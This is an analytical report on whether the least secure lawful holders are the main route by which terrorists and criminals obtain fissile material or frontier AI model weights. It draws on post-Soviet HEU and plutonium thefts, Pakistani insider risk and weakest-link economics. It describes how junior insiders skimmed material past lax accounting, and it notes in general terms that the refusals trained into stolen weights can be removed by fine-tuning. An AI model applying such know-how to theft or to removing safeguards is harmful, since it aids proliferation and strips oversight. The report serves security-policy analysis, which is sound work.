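# Weakly secured legitimate holders as a route to terrorists and criminals: post-Soviet and Pakistani nuclear cases, and AI model weights

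## Legitimate holders, fissile material and model weights

Governments, companies and laboratories lawfully hold some things that would be very dangerous in the hands of terrorists or criminals. The material for nuclear weapons is the oldest example, and the trained weights of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models may be becoming another. In both fields, several holders have the same kind of thing, but some guard it less well than others. If the best-guarded holders are hard to rob, do thieves get it from the worst-guarded one instead?

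In this report, a legitimate holder is a state, company or other body that lawfully possesses the material or the model. The weak link is the legitimate holder whose security is easiest to defeat. A non-state actor is a terrorist group, a criminal group or an individual acting for no government. The AI record is much shorter than the nuclear one. The nuclear evidence comes mainly from the former Soviet Union, where thieves took material of the kind used in weapons, and Pakistan, where the fear has been of insiders and extremists.

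### Why the nuclear route runs through states

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, an isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the product highly enriched uranium (HEU) once U-235 makes up 20% or more of it. Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors create it in uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. HEU and separated plutonium are the weapons-usable materials, and every nuclear weapon requires at least one of them.

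Building such plants for a weapons programme has so far required a state's money, engineers and patience. Making the material accounted for more than 90% of the work in the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first bombs, according to the Belfer Center's *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, a 2010 paper by Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Evgeniy Maslin. Bunn made the same point in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded on openparliament.ca, and said the task was well beyond any plausible terrorist group. Much of this literature is Bunn's work, so agreement from other sources is useful. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), written by an American expert committee, also treats getting enough fissile material as the greatest barrier to an improvised bomb, ahead of expertise.

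A group that cannot make fissile material has to get it from someone who already has it. Bunn and Maslin therefore conclude that states can prevent nuclear terrorism altogether by keeping their stocks out of terrorist hands. Counter-terrorism rarely offers such a complete solution, and this one depends entirely on terrorists remaining unable to produce the material themselves.

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that at the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that had not been through a reactor and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, but most of the plutonium is not. Much of this non-weapons plutonium is civilian material in Britain, France and Russia. States without nuclear weapons hold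 about 4 tonnes of HEU.

Lawful holders keep fissile material in places ranging from military stores to university campuses. After the attacks of September 2001, Issues in Science and Technology's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* described scores of sites around the world that had enough material for a bomb but weaker defences than terrorists and criminals had already shown they could overcome. Bunn and Maslin cite a review of research reactors, which are used for experiments and often run on highly enriched uranium (HEU). Although these reactors had already received American-sponsored security upgrades, some relied entirely on outside forces to respond to a theft and had never rehearsed with them. One did not search vehicles leaving the site, and another let people near nuclear material without background checks. Those findings date from 2010 or earlier and are weak evidence of the same reactors'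 security now, but they indicate how poor a lawful holder's security can be.

Analysts often measure losses in significant quantities, an IAEA unit. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of a nuclear explosive. It is set at 25 kg of U-235 contained in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA uses these figures to plan inspections meant to detect a government diverting its own material. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warned against the common practice of reading them as the minimum for a weapon. He added that a lower plutonium figure would require a chronically underfunded agency to inspect more often, which makes any revision a political matter. Because the unit is an accounting convention, a theft below it is not necessarily harmless. The unit is still useful for showing scale. The world's separated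 plutonium comes to roughly 71,000 significant quantities, so a holder could suffer a grave loss that is too small a share of its stock to notice in the totals.

Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security. IAEA inspections do not provide physical protection, but the agency offers guidance, including *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020). The guide defines an insider as a person with authorised access to material, facilities or sensitive information who could commit or assist an unauthorised act. Insiders have some mix of access, authority and knowledge, and may not need all three. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant could still issue a counterfeit delivery order. Contractors, vendors and visiting inspectors are also potential insiders, as is an employee who unknowingly clicks a malicious link. Recent retirees fit the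 same description for most practical purposes, because they still have their knowledge after handing back their passes. Insiders are hard to stop because they can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and can spread a theft over a long time.

### Model weights

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, examines the theft of weights from frontier models, which match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. It also proposes five security levels for protecting them. Weights are the natural target because they are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing and research. According to RAND, an attacker who copies them can exploit them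 for their own use.

Most developers of closed models keep the weights on computers they control, and customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). Some safeguards against misuse surround the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and the power to close accounts. These run on the developer's systems, so they don't protect a copy on someone else's machines. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Someone with a copy can gradually remove these by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of their own choosing. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, said that once someone has the weights there is "almost nothing to stop an actor from being able to abuse the model".

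Even when safeguards present almost no obstacle, running a frontier model takes a lot of specialised hardware and people who know how to operate it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge that for the largest models these requirements concentrate the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. Some of the co-authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models and so has some interest in stressing the barriers. A small criminal group with a stolen frontier model would nonetheless have to buy or rent machines to run it.

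The models that Z.AI publishes are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights. No theft is necessary, and the developer cannot take the release back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. The comparison with fissile material is weaker here because no state makes HEU freely available. The argument that terrorists must steal from a holder because they have no other source does not carry over to AI without further evidence.

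### Object, knowledge and use

When something leaks from a holder, it matters whether outsiders get the object itself, the knowledge of how to make or operate it, or temporary use of it.

In the nuclear field, the object is highly enriched uranium, plutonium or a finished weapon. Bunn notes in *Beyond Crises* that the genuine thefts have been of material, never of weapons, and that the IAEA has documented about 18 cases of theft or loss. Knowledge can spread without the material, as when the network around the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to other states. Such knowledge can save a government years, but a terrorist group without an enrichment plant would still face the main barrier, which is obtaining fissile material. Temporary use has hardly any nuclear counterpart, since nobody can use a bomb and then return it.

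With AI, temporary use is normal. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and its partner Microsoft, and that third parties reached its most capable models through the API. Even this restrictive arrangement involved two legitimate holders. Unauthorised access means using a model without permission while it still runs on its holder's computers, for instance with a stolen password. It can do serious damage, but the holder may notice it and can cut it off, and the intruder usually still has to get past the model's trained refusals. If the weights are stolen, the holder loses all of these controls at once.

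The distinction between using a model and possessing it is not perfectly sharp. Someone with enough access can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which permanently copies part of its ability without obtaining the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this technique distillation. AI developers can also leak knowledge, such as training methods and source code, which helps a rival company considerably but is of little use to a criminal without a data centre.

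Theft of model weights is harder to detect and reverse than theft of HEU. A competent stocktake should reveal missing HEU, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Police can seize stolen uranium and weigh it, but nobody can confirm that the last copy of a file has been deleted. HEU also stays usable for longer than any human institution lasts, while newer models soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that whether this limits the value of stolen weights depends on what the attacker wants them for. A government racing its rivals may find an old model of little use, but a criminal who needs a particular capability has no reason to care about better models if the stolen one provides it.

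### Loss and deliberate transfer

A state might also give nuclear material to a terrorist group. Most analysts think this unlikely, and an article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences gives the usual reason, which is that a hostile state would have to fear being identified as the source and suffering overwhelming retaliation. Nuclear forensics, the laboratory analysis of captured material or of debris from an explosion, makes the threat of retaliation more credible because it can identify or exclude likely sources. A National Academies committee found, however, that war, political instability, corruption or a financial crisis could give a state with nuclear assets an incentive to help terrorists.

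The weak-link question is about loss, in which a holder intends to keep control and fails. Deterrence is much less effective against loss than against deliberate transfer. Fear of retaliation may persuade a government to pay for better guards, but it cannot stop a theft that the government doesn't know about. Some cases can fall between loss and transfer. When a guard sells material for cash, that is plainly insider theft. An officer who helps a militant group that part of his own government supports is harder to classify, and outsiders may never learn whose orders he was following. The Khan network raised this difficulty for nuclear knowledge, and Pakistan's relations with militants raise it for nuclear material.

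### The two nuclear cases

The Soviet Union left very large stocks of fissile material when it broke up in 1991. IPFM estimates that Russia alone still has about 88 of the world's roughly 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. Soviet security had depended on a police state that closed cities, watched employees, sealed borders and made severe punishment nearly certain. Managers kept accounts mainly to show that they had met production plans, rather than to check whether material was missing. These arrangements may have worked tolerably well while the Soviet state lasted. After it collapsed, the sites still had fences and ledgers, but without much of the state control that had made them sufficient. Some of the material was now also in newly independent countries, so the number of legitimate holders rose almost at once.

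Militant groups were active in Pakistan as it built its nuclear arsenal, and its army and intelligence service had supported some of them as instruments of policy in Afghanistan and against India. The stockpile Pakistan must guard is still growing, since IPFM lists it among the countries producing both plutonium and HEU for weapons. Bunn and Maslin called Pakistan's nuclear security substantial, but thought it faced immense threats from insiders, some with a demonstrated sympathy for Islamic extremists, and from possible assaults by scores or even hundreds of armed attackers. The National Academies name economic collapse in Pakistan as one event that could loosen control over weapons, material or expertise, and cite the Soviet breakup as evidence of how suddenly such events can happen.

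"Weakly secured" thus covers two different conditions. Post-Soviet sites were poorly protected against fairly ordinary thieves, while Pakistan has much stronger protection but faces unusually dangerous and well-placed enemies. Counting guards and cameras would rank Pakistan far above a Russian research institute of the early 1990s, but would not account for who was trying to get in or who was already inside.

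## Why the least secure holder might set the risk for everyone

A terrorist group looking for fissile material needs only one holder to fail. Economists have a model for such situations that makes the weak-link claim more precise.

### The weakest-link model

A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, as flood protection does. The usual theory adds up what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the amount of protection everyone gets is the smallest individual contribution:

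X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

He called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many laboratories look for a cure that any one of them might find.

Hirshleifer's fairly optimistic result was that people neglect a weakest-link good less than an ordinary one, because a member who shirks cannot rely on the others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments, with free riding (leaving the work to others) lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

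The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the rule to the reliability and security of computer systems. One of his illustrations is a city wall of uneven height, where the defence depends on the lowest point. Suppose two people build the wall. Builder 1 chooses an effort x₁, pays c₁ for each unit of it, and gains v₁ if the defence succeeds. If P is the probability of success, his expected payoff is

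v₁ · P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c₁x₁

A builder who builds higher than his neighbour spends money without improving the defence. He therefore matches his neighbour's height until building higher is no longer worth the cost to him. The builder with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost reaches that point first, and so sets the height of the whole wall. That height is the best the builders can reach when each decides separately. They can also end up with less, since two builders who each expect the other to do nothing will both do nothing. When costs differ between builders, a larger group does worse because it is more likely to include someone with very high costs.

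Hirshleifer's optimism depends on the careless member suffering along with everyone else, but a holder of dangerous material may not suffer. A bomb made from one country's uranium could go off in another. Bunn (2006), *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, notes that countries that do not feel threatened by nuclear terrorism have an incentive to spend too little on nuclear security. Even a worried country gains less from guarding its own stock if it thinks most of the danger comes from thefts elsewhere. In Varian's notation, v is small for such a holder, so poor security may be a rational choice.

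*Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) distinguishes weakest-link games, in which an attacker exploits one member's poor protection to harm every member, from weakest-target games, in which the members depend on each other less. For example, a burglar who picks the least protected house on a street leaves the neighbours unharmed. Theft of fissile material or model weights shares features of both games, because the thief may pick the least protected holder, as a burglar would, but the theft can harm people far from that holder.

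If a careless holder does not bear the cost of the damage it causes, one remedy is to make it liable. Under strict liability, a party pays for the damage however much care it took. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule this does not in general produce the right level of effort, but that a standard of due care, which makes parties liable only if they fall below it, can. The standard also gives everyone a level to converge on.

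Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating 5,000 organisations facing 50 ransomware groups, criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The organisations were better off when a rule made each of them spend at least 2% of its resources on security every round than when each made the best possible decision for itself. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. The result is decent support for minimum standards, but ransomware victims mostly lose their own money, so the simulation leaves out the harm to outsiders that matters most with uranium or weights.

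### The chance that somebody leaks

The minimum rule is too strict in one respect, since a well-guarded holder can leak too. Let pᵢ be the chance that holder i leaks in a given year. If the leaks are independent, meaning that one holder's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely, then the chance that nobody leaks is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The chance of at least one leak is therefore

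1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply together for every holder".

In an example with invented figures, three of five holders each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, and the other two each have a 10% chance. The chance that none leaks is 0.99³ × 0.9², or about 79%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 21%. The expected number of leaks is 0.23 a year, and the two weak holders account for 0.20 of that, or 87%. Reducing their chances to 1% each would cut the yearly chance of at least one leak to about 5%, but that still comes to roughly 40% over a decade.

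The formula assumes that each holder's risk of a leak is independent of the others'. This describes an employee who steals from his own workplace reasonably well, since he is not choosing among employers, but it poorly describes a group that compares holders and targets the one where it expects to succeed. Suppose instead that one group makes one attempt a year, knows which holders are the easiest targets, and has a 1% or 10% chance of success depending on which holder it tries.

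| Security of the five invented holders | Yearly chance of a leak if leaks are independent | Yearly chance of a leak if one group tries an easiest holder |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 1%, two at 10% | 21% | 10% |
| The three strong holders made perfect | 19% | 10% |
| One weak holder brought to 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Both weak holders brought to 1% | 5% | 1% |

If a group chooses which holder to target, securing only one of the two weak holders achieves nothing, because the group goes to the other. This case is much closer to Hirshleifer's chain.

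Bunn built his model of nuclear terrorism around attempts for this reason. Some earlier models had given every facility a fixed chance of theft, so risk rose in proportion to the number of facilities. Bunn instead assumed a few groups making a few attempts. His numerical example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or nuclear material. Each attempt has about a 5.6% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, which puts the overall risk of an explosion at a little over 3% a year, or 29% over ten years. He offered the inputs as plausible guesses and invited readers to substitute their own, so the 29% deserves little weight.

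The model's structure is more useful. The weakest sites account for most of the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and more likely to succeed there. Extra sites add risk mainly by making it more likely that at least one site's security is weak enough for a group to defeat. The size of a stock matters little, and Bunn judged a site with enough material for a thousand bombs to be hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

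A group can only choose the weakest holder if it knows which one that is. Bunn found it somewhat puzzling that he knew of no confirmed terrorist assault on a nuclear site that was clearly meant to steal material, even though some research reactors with HEU had no more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. He suggested that terrorists may not know which sites have the material or how they are guarded, may expect an open raid to set off an enormous search, or may not yet feel ready to build a bomb. Measures against insiders are particularly hard to observe from outside. A thief with poor information is closer to the middle column of the table than to the last.

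A determined group may also respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, in which case the 1% in the bottom row would not stay at 1%. Bunn thought there must be some limit to this, but that nobody knew where it was.

If holders rely on the same software or contractor, one break-in may also expose several of them at once. If the five invented holders shared a supplier with a 5% yearly chance of exposing them all, the overall chance of a leak would rise from 21% to 25%, and each strong holder's chance would rise from 1% to about 6%. Reducing each weak holder's risk, apart from the supplier, to 1% would then leave an overall chance of about 10%, twice what it would be without the supplier. Inspecting only the holders would miss the half of that risk that comes from the supplier.

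### Four conditions for a main route

A weak holder can account for nearly all the leaks and still not be where terrorists and criminals get what they want. For it to be their main route, four things have to be true:

1. A non-state actor can beat the holder's security.
2. The thief and the eventual user find each other, if they are not the same people.
3. The stolen thing works outside the holder's hands.
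4. No easier route leads to the same capability.

The least secure of five excellent holders might still be beyond the reach of any criminal group, because "least secure" is only a ranking. Bunn compares the range of security levels across sites with the range of attackers' abilities, and theft is a serious risk only where the two overlap. No binding global rules exist, so security tends to cluster around what each country's rules require, and weak sites are likely to be concentrated in particular countries. Attackers' abilities also vary by place, and Bunn thought comparable facilities would need considerably more protection in Pakistan than in Canada.

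Varian makes this point with an economic model of one attacker and one defender, each of whom compares the cost of effort with what they stand to gain. If the defender has the lower cost relative to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter the attack. If the attacker has the lower relative cost, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps trying.

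A thief who has no use for a bomb also needs a buyer. None of the cases of stolen HEU or plutonium that Bunn knew of in 2006 appeared to involve a real buyer or to have come close to a sale. Buyer and seller each have to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent, and Bunn considers this a major barrier. He concedes that the evidence may be skewed, because competent thieves with real buyers are the least likely to get caught. A thief of model weights also needs a buyer if he wants to be paid, but otherwise he can post the file online, where users will find it without ever meeting him.

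In Bunn's example, a group that gets hold of a nuclear weapon or the material for one has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The combined chance is 28%, so nearly three-quarters of successful acquisitions lead to no explosion. These figures are again guesses. Bunn cites a 1977 American government study, according to which a small group with a modest machine shop might be able to build a crude bomb. Similarly, a group that obtains AI model weights needs the hardware and skill to run the model and has to remove its trained refusals.

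The condition about easier routes differs from the others because theft may still be possible when the condition fails, though most people would no longer choose it. Bunn assumes that direct theft by outsiders or insiders accounts for 65% of an attempt's chance of obtaining a weapon or material, the black market for 30% and deliberate supply by a state for 5%. He also expects theft to be the main source of anything on the black market. Nearly all of the nuclear risk in his example therefore comes from holders that failed to guard their stock.

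Open-weight models already offer an easier route to some capabilities than stealing guarded weights, so the weak-link argument applies only to capabilities that open-weight models lack.

### What a leak supplies

The formula for at least one leak fits fissile material and model weights differently. Fissile material gets used up, and a bomb needs a certain amount of it, so a small theft may be useless alone. In the example with two weak holders, the chance of two or more leaks in the same year is only 1.6%, against 21% for at least one. If a bomb required material from two thefts, the yearly danger would be far below 21%. This protection is incomplete, because a group could steal enough HEU in one large theft, or collect it over many years, since it stays usable.

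One complete stolen copy of a model's weights can supply every other user, so a second theft of the same model adds nothing. The relevant risk is therefore the probability of at least one leak, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). This formula applies only if the holders have the same model. HEU from a research reactor can serve broadly the same purpose as HEU from a weapons store, but stealing an old, mediocre model from a careless company doesn't give the thief a frontier model.

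Even when uranium goes missing, the loss can be hard to detect and the material hard to recover. At plants that process a lot of material, an insider may be able to remove small amounts unnoticed. Once the material has left the site, the owner no longer knows where to look. Bunn points out that enough for a bomb would fit in a briefcase and that its weak radiation is difficult to detect.

Recovering weights runs into what Sastry, Heim and colleagues, following other researchers, call the "copy problem" (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers how the American government would cope if a foreign actor stole a powerful model's weights. It warns that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond, and recommends having the protections in place before developers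 build sufficiently capable systems.

The need for hardware reduces this risk. Two people cannot make full use of the same chip at once, just as they cannot with the same uranium, so everyone who downloads a stolen model still has to find machines to run it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a trained model might take only a few dozen chips, whereas training a frontier model takes a large data centre. Needing a few dozen chips would stop someone with only a laptop, but not a criminal organisation that can rent computers, and a government would find so small an operation very hard to spot.

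Stolen weights also give their users an advantage only until a published model can do the same things, so the advantage lasts no longer than the lag between guarded and published models.

### The nuclear analogy

Some prominent writers on AI policy think governments should copy a good deal from nuclear non-proliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both are physical goods made by an elaborate industrial process. The paper argues that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. Governments could license chip sales, keep count of the chips and inspect the places that hold them.

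Through the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States helped to secure dangerous material in the former Soviet Union. It wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material because neither country gains from a theft. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this example to argue that the United States should urge China to safeguard its chips for the same reason.

However, they compare chips to uranium, and weights to secret information about weapons, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone can exploit indefinitely once it is public. A weak-link argument about weights therefore can't simply rely on their uranium comparison.

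Sastry and colleagues examined the comparison between computing power and uranium in detail and found it encouraging but inexact. They liken training a model to enriching uranium, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it. Chips should be easier to control in one way, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders will not find them. Nuclear controls also took decades and several crises to develop, and disputes over them continue.

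Their most important reservation concerns model weights, for which they find no obvious nuclear parallel. Bomb designs alone have often not been enough for proliferation. But someone with moderate expertise who obtains published weights can skip training, the step for which computing power was such a barrier. A leaked model is as easy to copy as a blueprint, but most of the expensive work has already been done. Even if controls on chips worked well for years, one leak could undo much of their effect.

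Hendrycks and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want better security for weights as well as controls on chips. More contentiously, they would protect weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders but would not try to keep out the most capable states. They argue that keeping those states out could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also think that publishing the weights of a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower.

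This is a sensible priority if terrorists are the main concern, but it treats theft by states and theft by terrorists as more separate than they may be. A government that steals a model may guard its copy badly. In the five-holder example, adding a sixth holder with a 10% chance of leaking raises the total risk from 21% to 29%, whether that holder obtained its copy lawfully or stole it. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that every state has a strong interest in keeping such things from terrorists, but the Soviet successor states had that interest too, and thieves still got hold of their uranium.

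## Recorded thefts of weapons-usable material from former Soviet sites

Researchers have used court cases, press reports and interviews with officials to piece together what thieves took from former Soviet nuclear sites. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001) counts 13 confirmed cases of theft or diversion of more than a minuscule amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. In seven cases the authorities seized the material before it left the former Soviet Union, in five they recovered it abroad, and in one it has not been found.

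A year later, *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) reviewed the same cases. Potter ran the California centre, so the two lists are not independent. The table uses the amounts from the 2002 paper. The weight of U-235 is the amount of uranium multiplied by its enrichment. Most of the detail about the thieves comes from *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (Zaitseva and Hand, 2003), which draws on a Stanford University database of 700 smuggling incidents.

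| Case | Likely or known source | Material | Thief | How it came to light | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, May–Sept 1992 | Luch institute | 1.5 kg at 90% (1,350 g U-235) | Leonid Smirnov, employee | Police arrested him over something else | None |
| Vilnius, early 1992 | Physics institute, Obninsk | 150 g at 50% (75 g) | Unknown | Police found it in a bank vault, inside a beryllium shipment | Beryllium reportedly bound for North Korea |
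| Andreeva Guba, July 1993 | Naval fuel store | 1.8 kg at 36% (648 g) | Servicemen, with a guard's help | Security forces noticed missing fuel rods | None known |
| Sevmorput, Nov 1993 | Naval shipyard | 4.5 kg at 20% (900 g) | Servicemen | A co-worker went to the authorities | None |
| St Petersburg, March 1994 | Elektrostal fuel plant | 3.05 kg at 90% (2,745 g) | Plant worker (disputed) | Security service arrested three sellers | None known |
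| Tengen, May 1994 | Possibly Arzamas-16, a weapons laboratory | 6 g plutonium | Unknown | German police searched a suspect's home over something else | Iraq suspected |
| Landshut, June 1994 | Obninsk | 0.8 g at 87.7% (1 g) | Unknown | Sting | Undercover police |
| Munich, Aug 1994 | Obninsk | 363 g plutonium | Unknown | Sting | Undercover police |
| Prague, Dec 1994 | Obninsk | 2.7 kg at 87.7% (2,368 g) | Unknown | Anonymous tip | None known |
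| Moscow, June 1995 | Elektrostal fuel plant | 1.7 kg at 21% (357 g) | Plant employee | Sting | None known |
| Sukhumi, 1992–97 | Vekua institute | About 2 kg at 90% (1,800 g) | Unknown | Inspectors found the stock gone | Unknown |
| Bulgaria, May 1999 | Unknown | 10 g at 76% (8 g) | Unknown | Customs officers searched a car | Unknown |
| Batumi, April 2000 | Unknown | 920 g at 30% (276 g) | Unknown | Georgian police arrested four people | Unknown |

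In grams of U-235, the cases add up to

1,350 + 75 + 648 + 900 + 2,745 + 1 + 2,368 + 357 + 1,800 + 8 + 276 = 10,528

or about 10.5 kg. One significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, so ten years of confirmed cases come to 42% of one. The 369 g of plutonium is less than 5% of the corresponding 8 kg. No thief in the table came close to either amount alone. The largest haul, at St Petersburg, contained 2.7 kg of U-235.

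The total depends heavily on which figures are used. One IAEA analyst put the enrichment of the Podolsk uranium at 45%, half the usual figure. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 100 g for Vilnius, and *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking* (Zaitseva 2007) gives 770 g for Batumi. An official at Sukhumi once put the loss there at 655 g, and some Russian analysts suspect that the St Petersburg case never happened. Using the lowest figure in each dispute and leaving out the St Petersburg case reduces the total to about 5.8 kg, or 23% of a significant quantity.

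### Podolsk and Sevmorput

Leonid Smirnov had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, his job included weighing HEU, accounting for it and dispensing it to research teams. The institute allowed for some "irretrievable loss" in processing, and Smirnov knew how much. He recalled in PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that he could take 3% of the recycled material without arousing suspicion.

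Smirnov stole the material between May and September 1992, while his colleagues were out smoking. Frontline's interview page *Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong in its heading, puts each removal at 50 to 70 g, while Zaitseva and Hand say 25 to 30 g. Reaching 1.5 kg would have taken him about 20 to 60 trips. The doors had no radiation detectors, and the guards were lenient, according to a Russian account on the PBS website. The books showed no theft because they already allowed for a loss of that size.

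Inflation was destroying the value of his pay, and a newspaper article about a uranium thief had given him the idea. He told investigators that he wanted a new stove and a refrigerator. He had no buyer in mind and was still trying to find out whether a market existed when police arrested him at Podolsk railway station in October. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police suspected him of stealing equipment from the institute and discovered the uranium only once he was in custody. A court gave him three years' probation.

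In a cruder theft on 27 November 1993, servicemen took fuel from the Sevmorput naval shipyard in Russia's far north. It contained 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to about 20%, the lowest level that counts as HEU. This was the largest theft by weight in the table, though the fuel contained less U-235 than the material Smirnov stole. Zaitseva and Hand describe the thieves of this period as unsophisticated men who sawed through padlocks and cut alarm wires, but nearly always got the material out unnoticed.

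About seven months after the Sevmorput theft, the brother of one suspect asked a co-worker to help him find a customer for the HEU, and the co-worker told the authorities. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, names the two main thieves as Aleksei Tikhomirov and Oleg Baranov, who each received three and a half years in prison. At both Podolsk and Sevmorput, weak security let the thieves in and out, but they failed to sell the HEU because they did not know anyone who wanted it.

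### Munich and Prague

On 10 August 1994 a Lufthansa flight from Moscow brought 560 g of mixed oxide, a reactor fuel made from uranium and plutonium, to Munich airport. The fuel contained 363 g of plutonium. Undercover German police had posed as buyers and had already obtained a sample of about a quarter of a gram in July. Courts later sentenced three brokers, Justiniano Torres, Julio Oroz and Javier Bengoechea, to between three years and four years ten months. The convictions did not establish who had taken the plutonium or where, although Potter and Sokova think it probably came from the physics institute at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow.

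Germans were outraged that their own intelligence service might have arranged for plutonium to travel on a passenger plane, and parliament opened an inquiry. The case also involved much more stolen material than the seizures earlier that year at Tengen and Landshut, in Germany, which came to only 6 g of plutonium and less than a gram of HEU.

Four months later an anonymous caller directed Czech police to a parked car in Prague, where they found 2.7 kg of uranium enriched to 87.7%. Four people eventually received sentences of three to nine years. In June 1995 the police recovered two more small amounts, apparently from the same source. Six months before the Prague seizure, a Slovak trader, Gustav Illich, had supplied German police with samples in the Landshut sting, and according to PBS one of these was identical to the Prague material.

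Smugglers who offer a gram as a sample often claim to have kilograms in reserve. In this case somebody did have kilograms, which makes the tiny seizures elsewhere in the record harder to dismiss. The Landshut sample held less than a gram of U-235, but it came from a stock more than three thousand times as large.

### Sukhumi

A 1992 inventory recorded highly enriched uranium (HEU) at the Vekua Physics and Technology Institute in Sukhumi, Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in a war that began that year. Fighting and its aftermath kept inspectors out until December 1997, when a Russian team found the site abandoned and the HEU gone. An IAEA mission in 2001 also found no HEU there.

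It is not publicly known who took the uranium, when, or how much there was. In 1998, after interviewing Georgian and Russian officials and IAEA experts, Potter first reported a loss of about 2 kg. In 2001 a senior official of the institute, Valter Kashiya, said only 655 g was missing and that it had turned up in Poland. A year later he said 655 g was his own laboratory's stock, and the whole institute might have had 2 kg or more. He also warned that the material might have gone to terrorists or to Iraq. Poland has never acknowledged recovering any such uranium, and Georgia did not report the loss to the IAEA.

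By the usual figures, Sukhumi lost 1.8 kg of U-235, about 7% of a significant quantity. It is the only one of the 13 cases in which the material is still missing, and the one in which the lawful holder had most completely stopped functioning. In the other cases, poorly paid guards and police eventually caught someone, often by luck, but at Sukhumi nobody was there to notice a theft for several years.

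### Who stole it

Zaitseva and Hand identified seven thefts or attempted thefts for which the site was known, and insiders committed six of them. The exception is presumably the Sukhumi case. Soviet planners had designed site security against outsiders and gave little thought to theft by trusted employees, so staff could easily defeat the internal controls. All the known insiders held junior positions, such as technician, factory worker, sailor or low-ranking naval officer.

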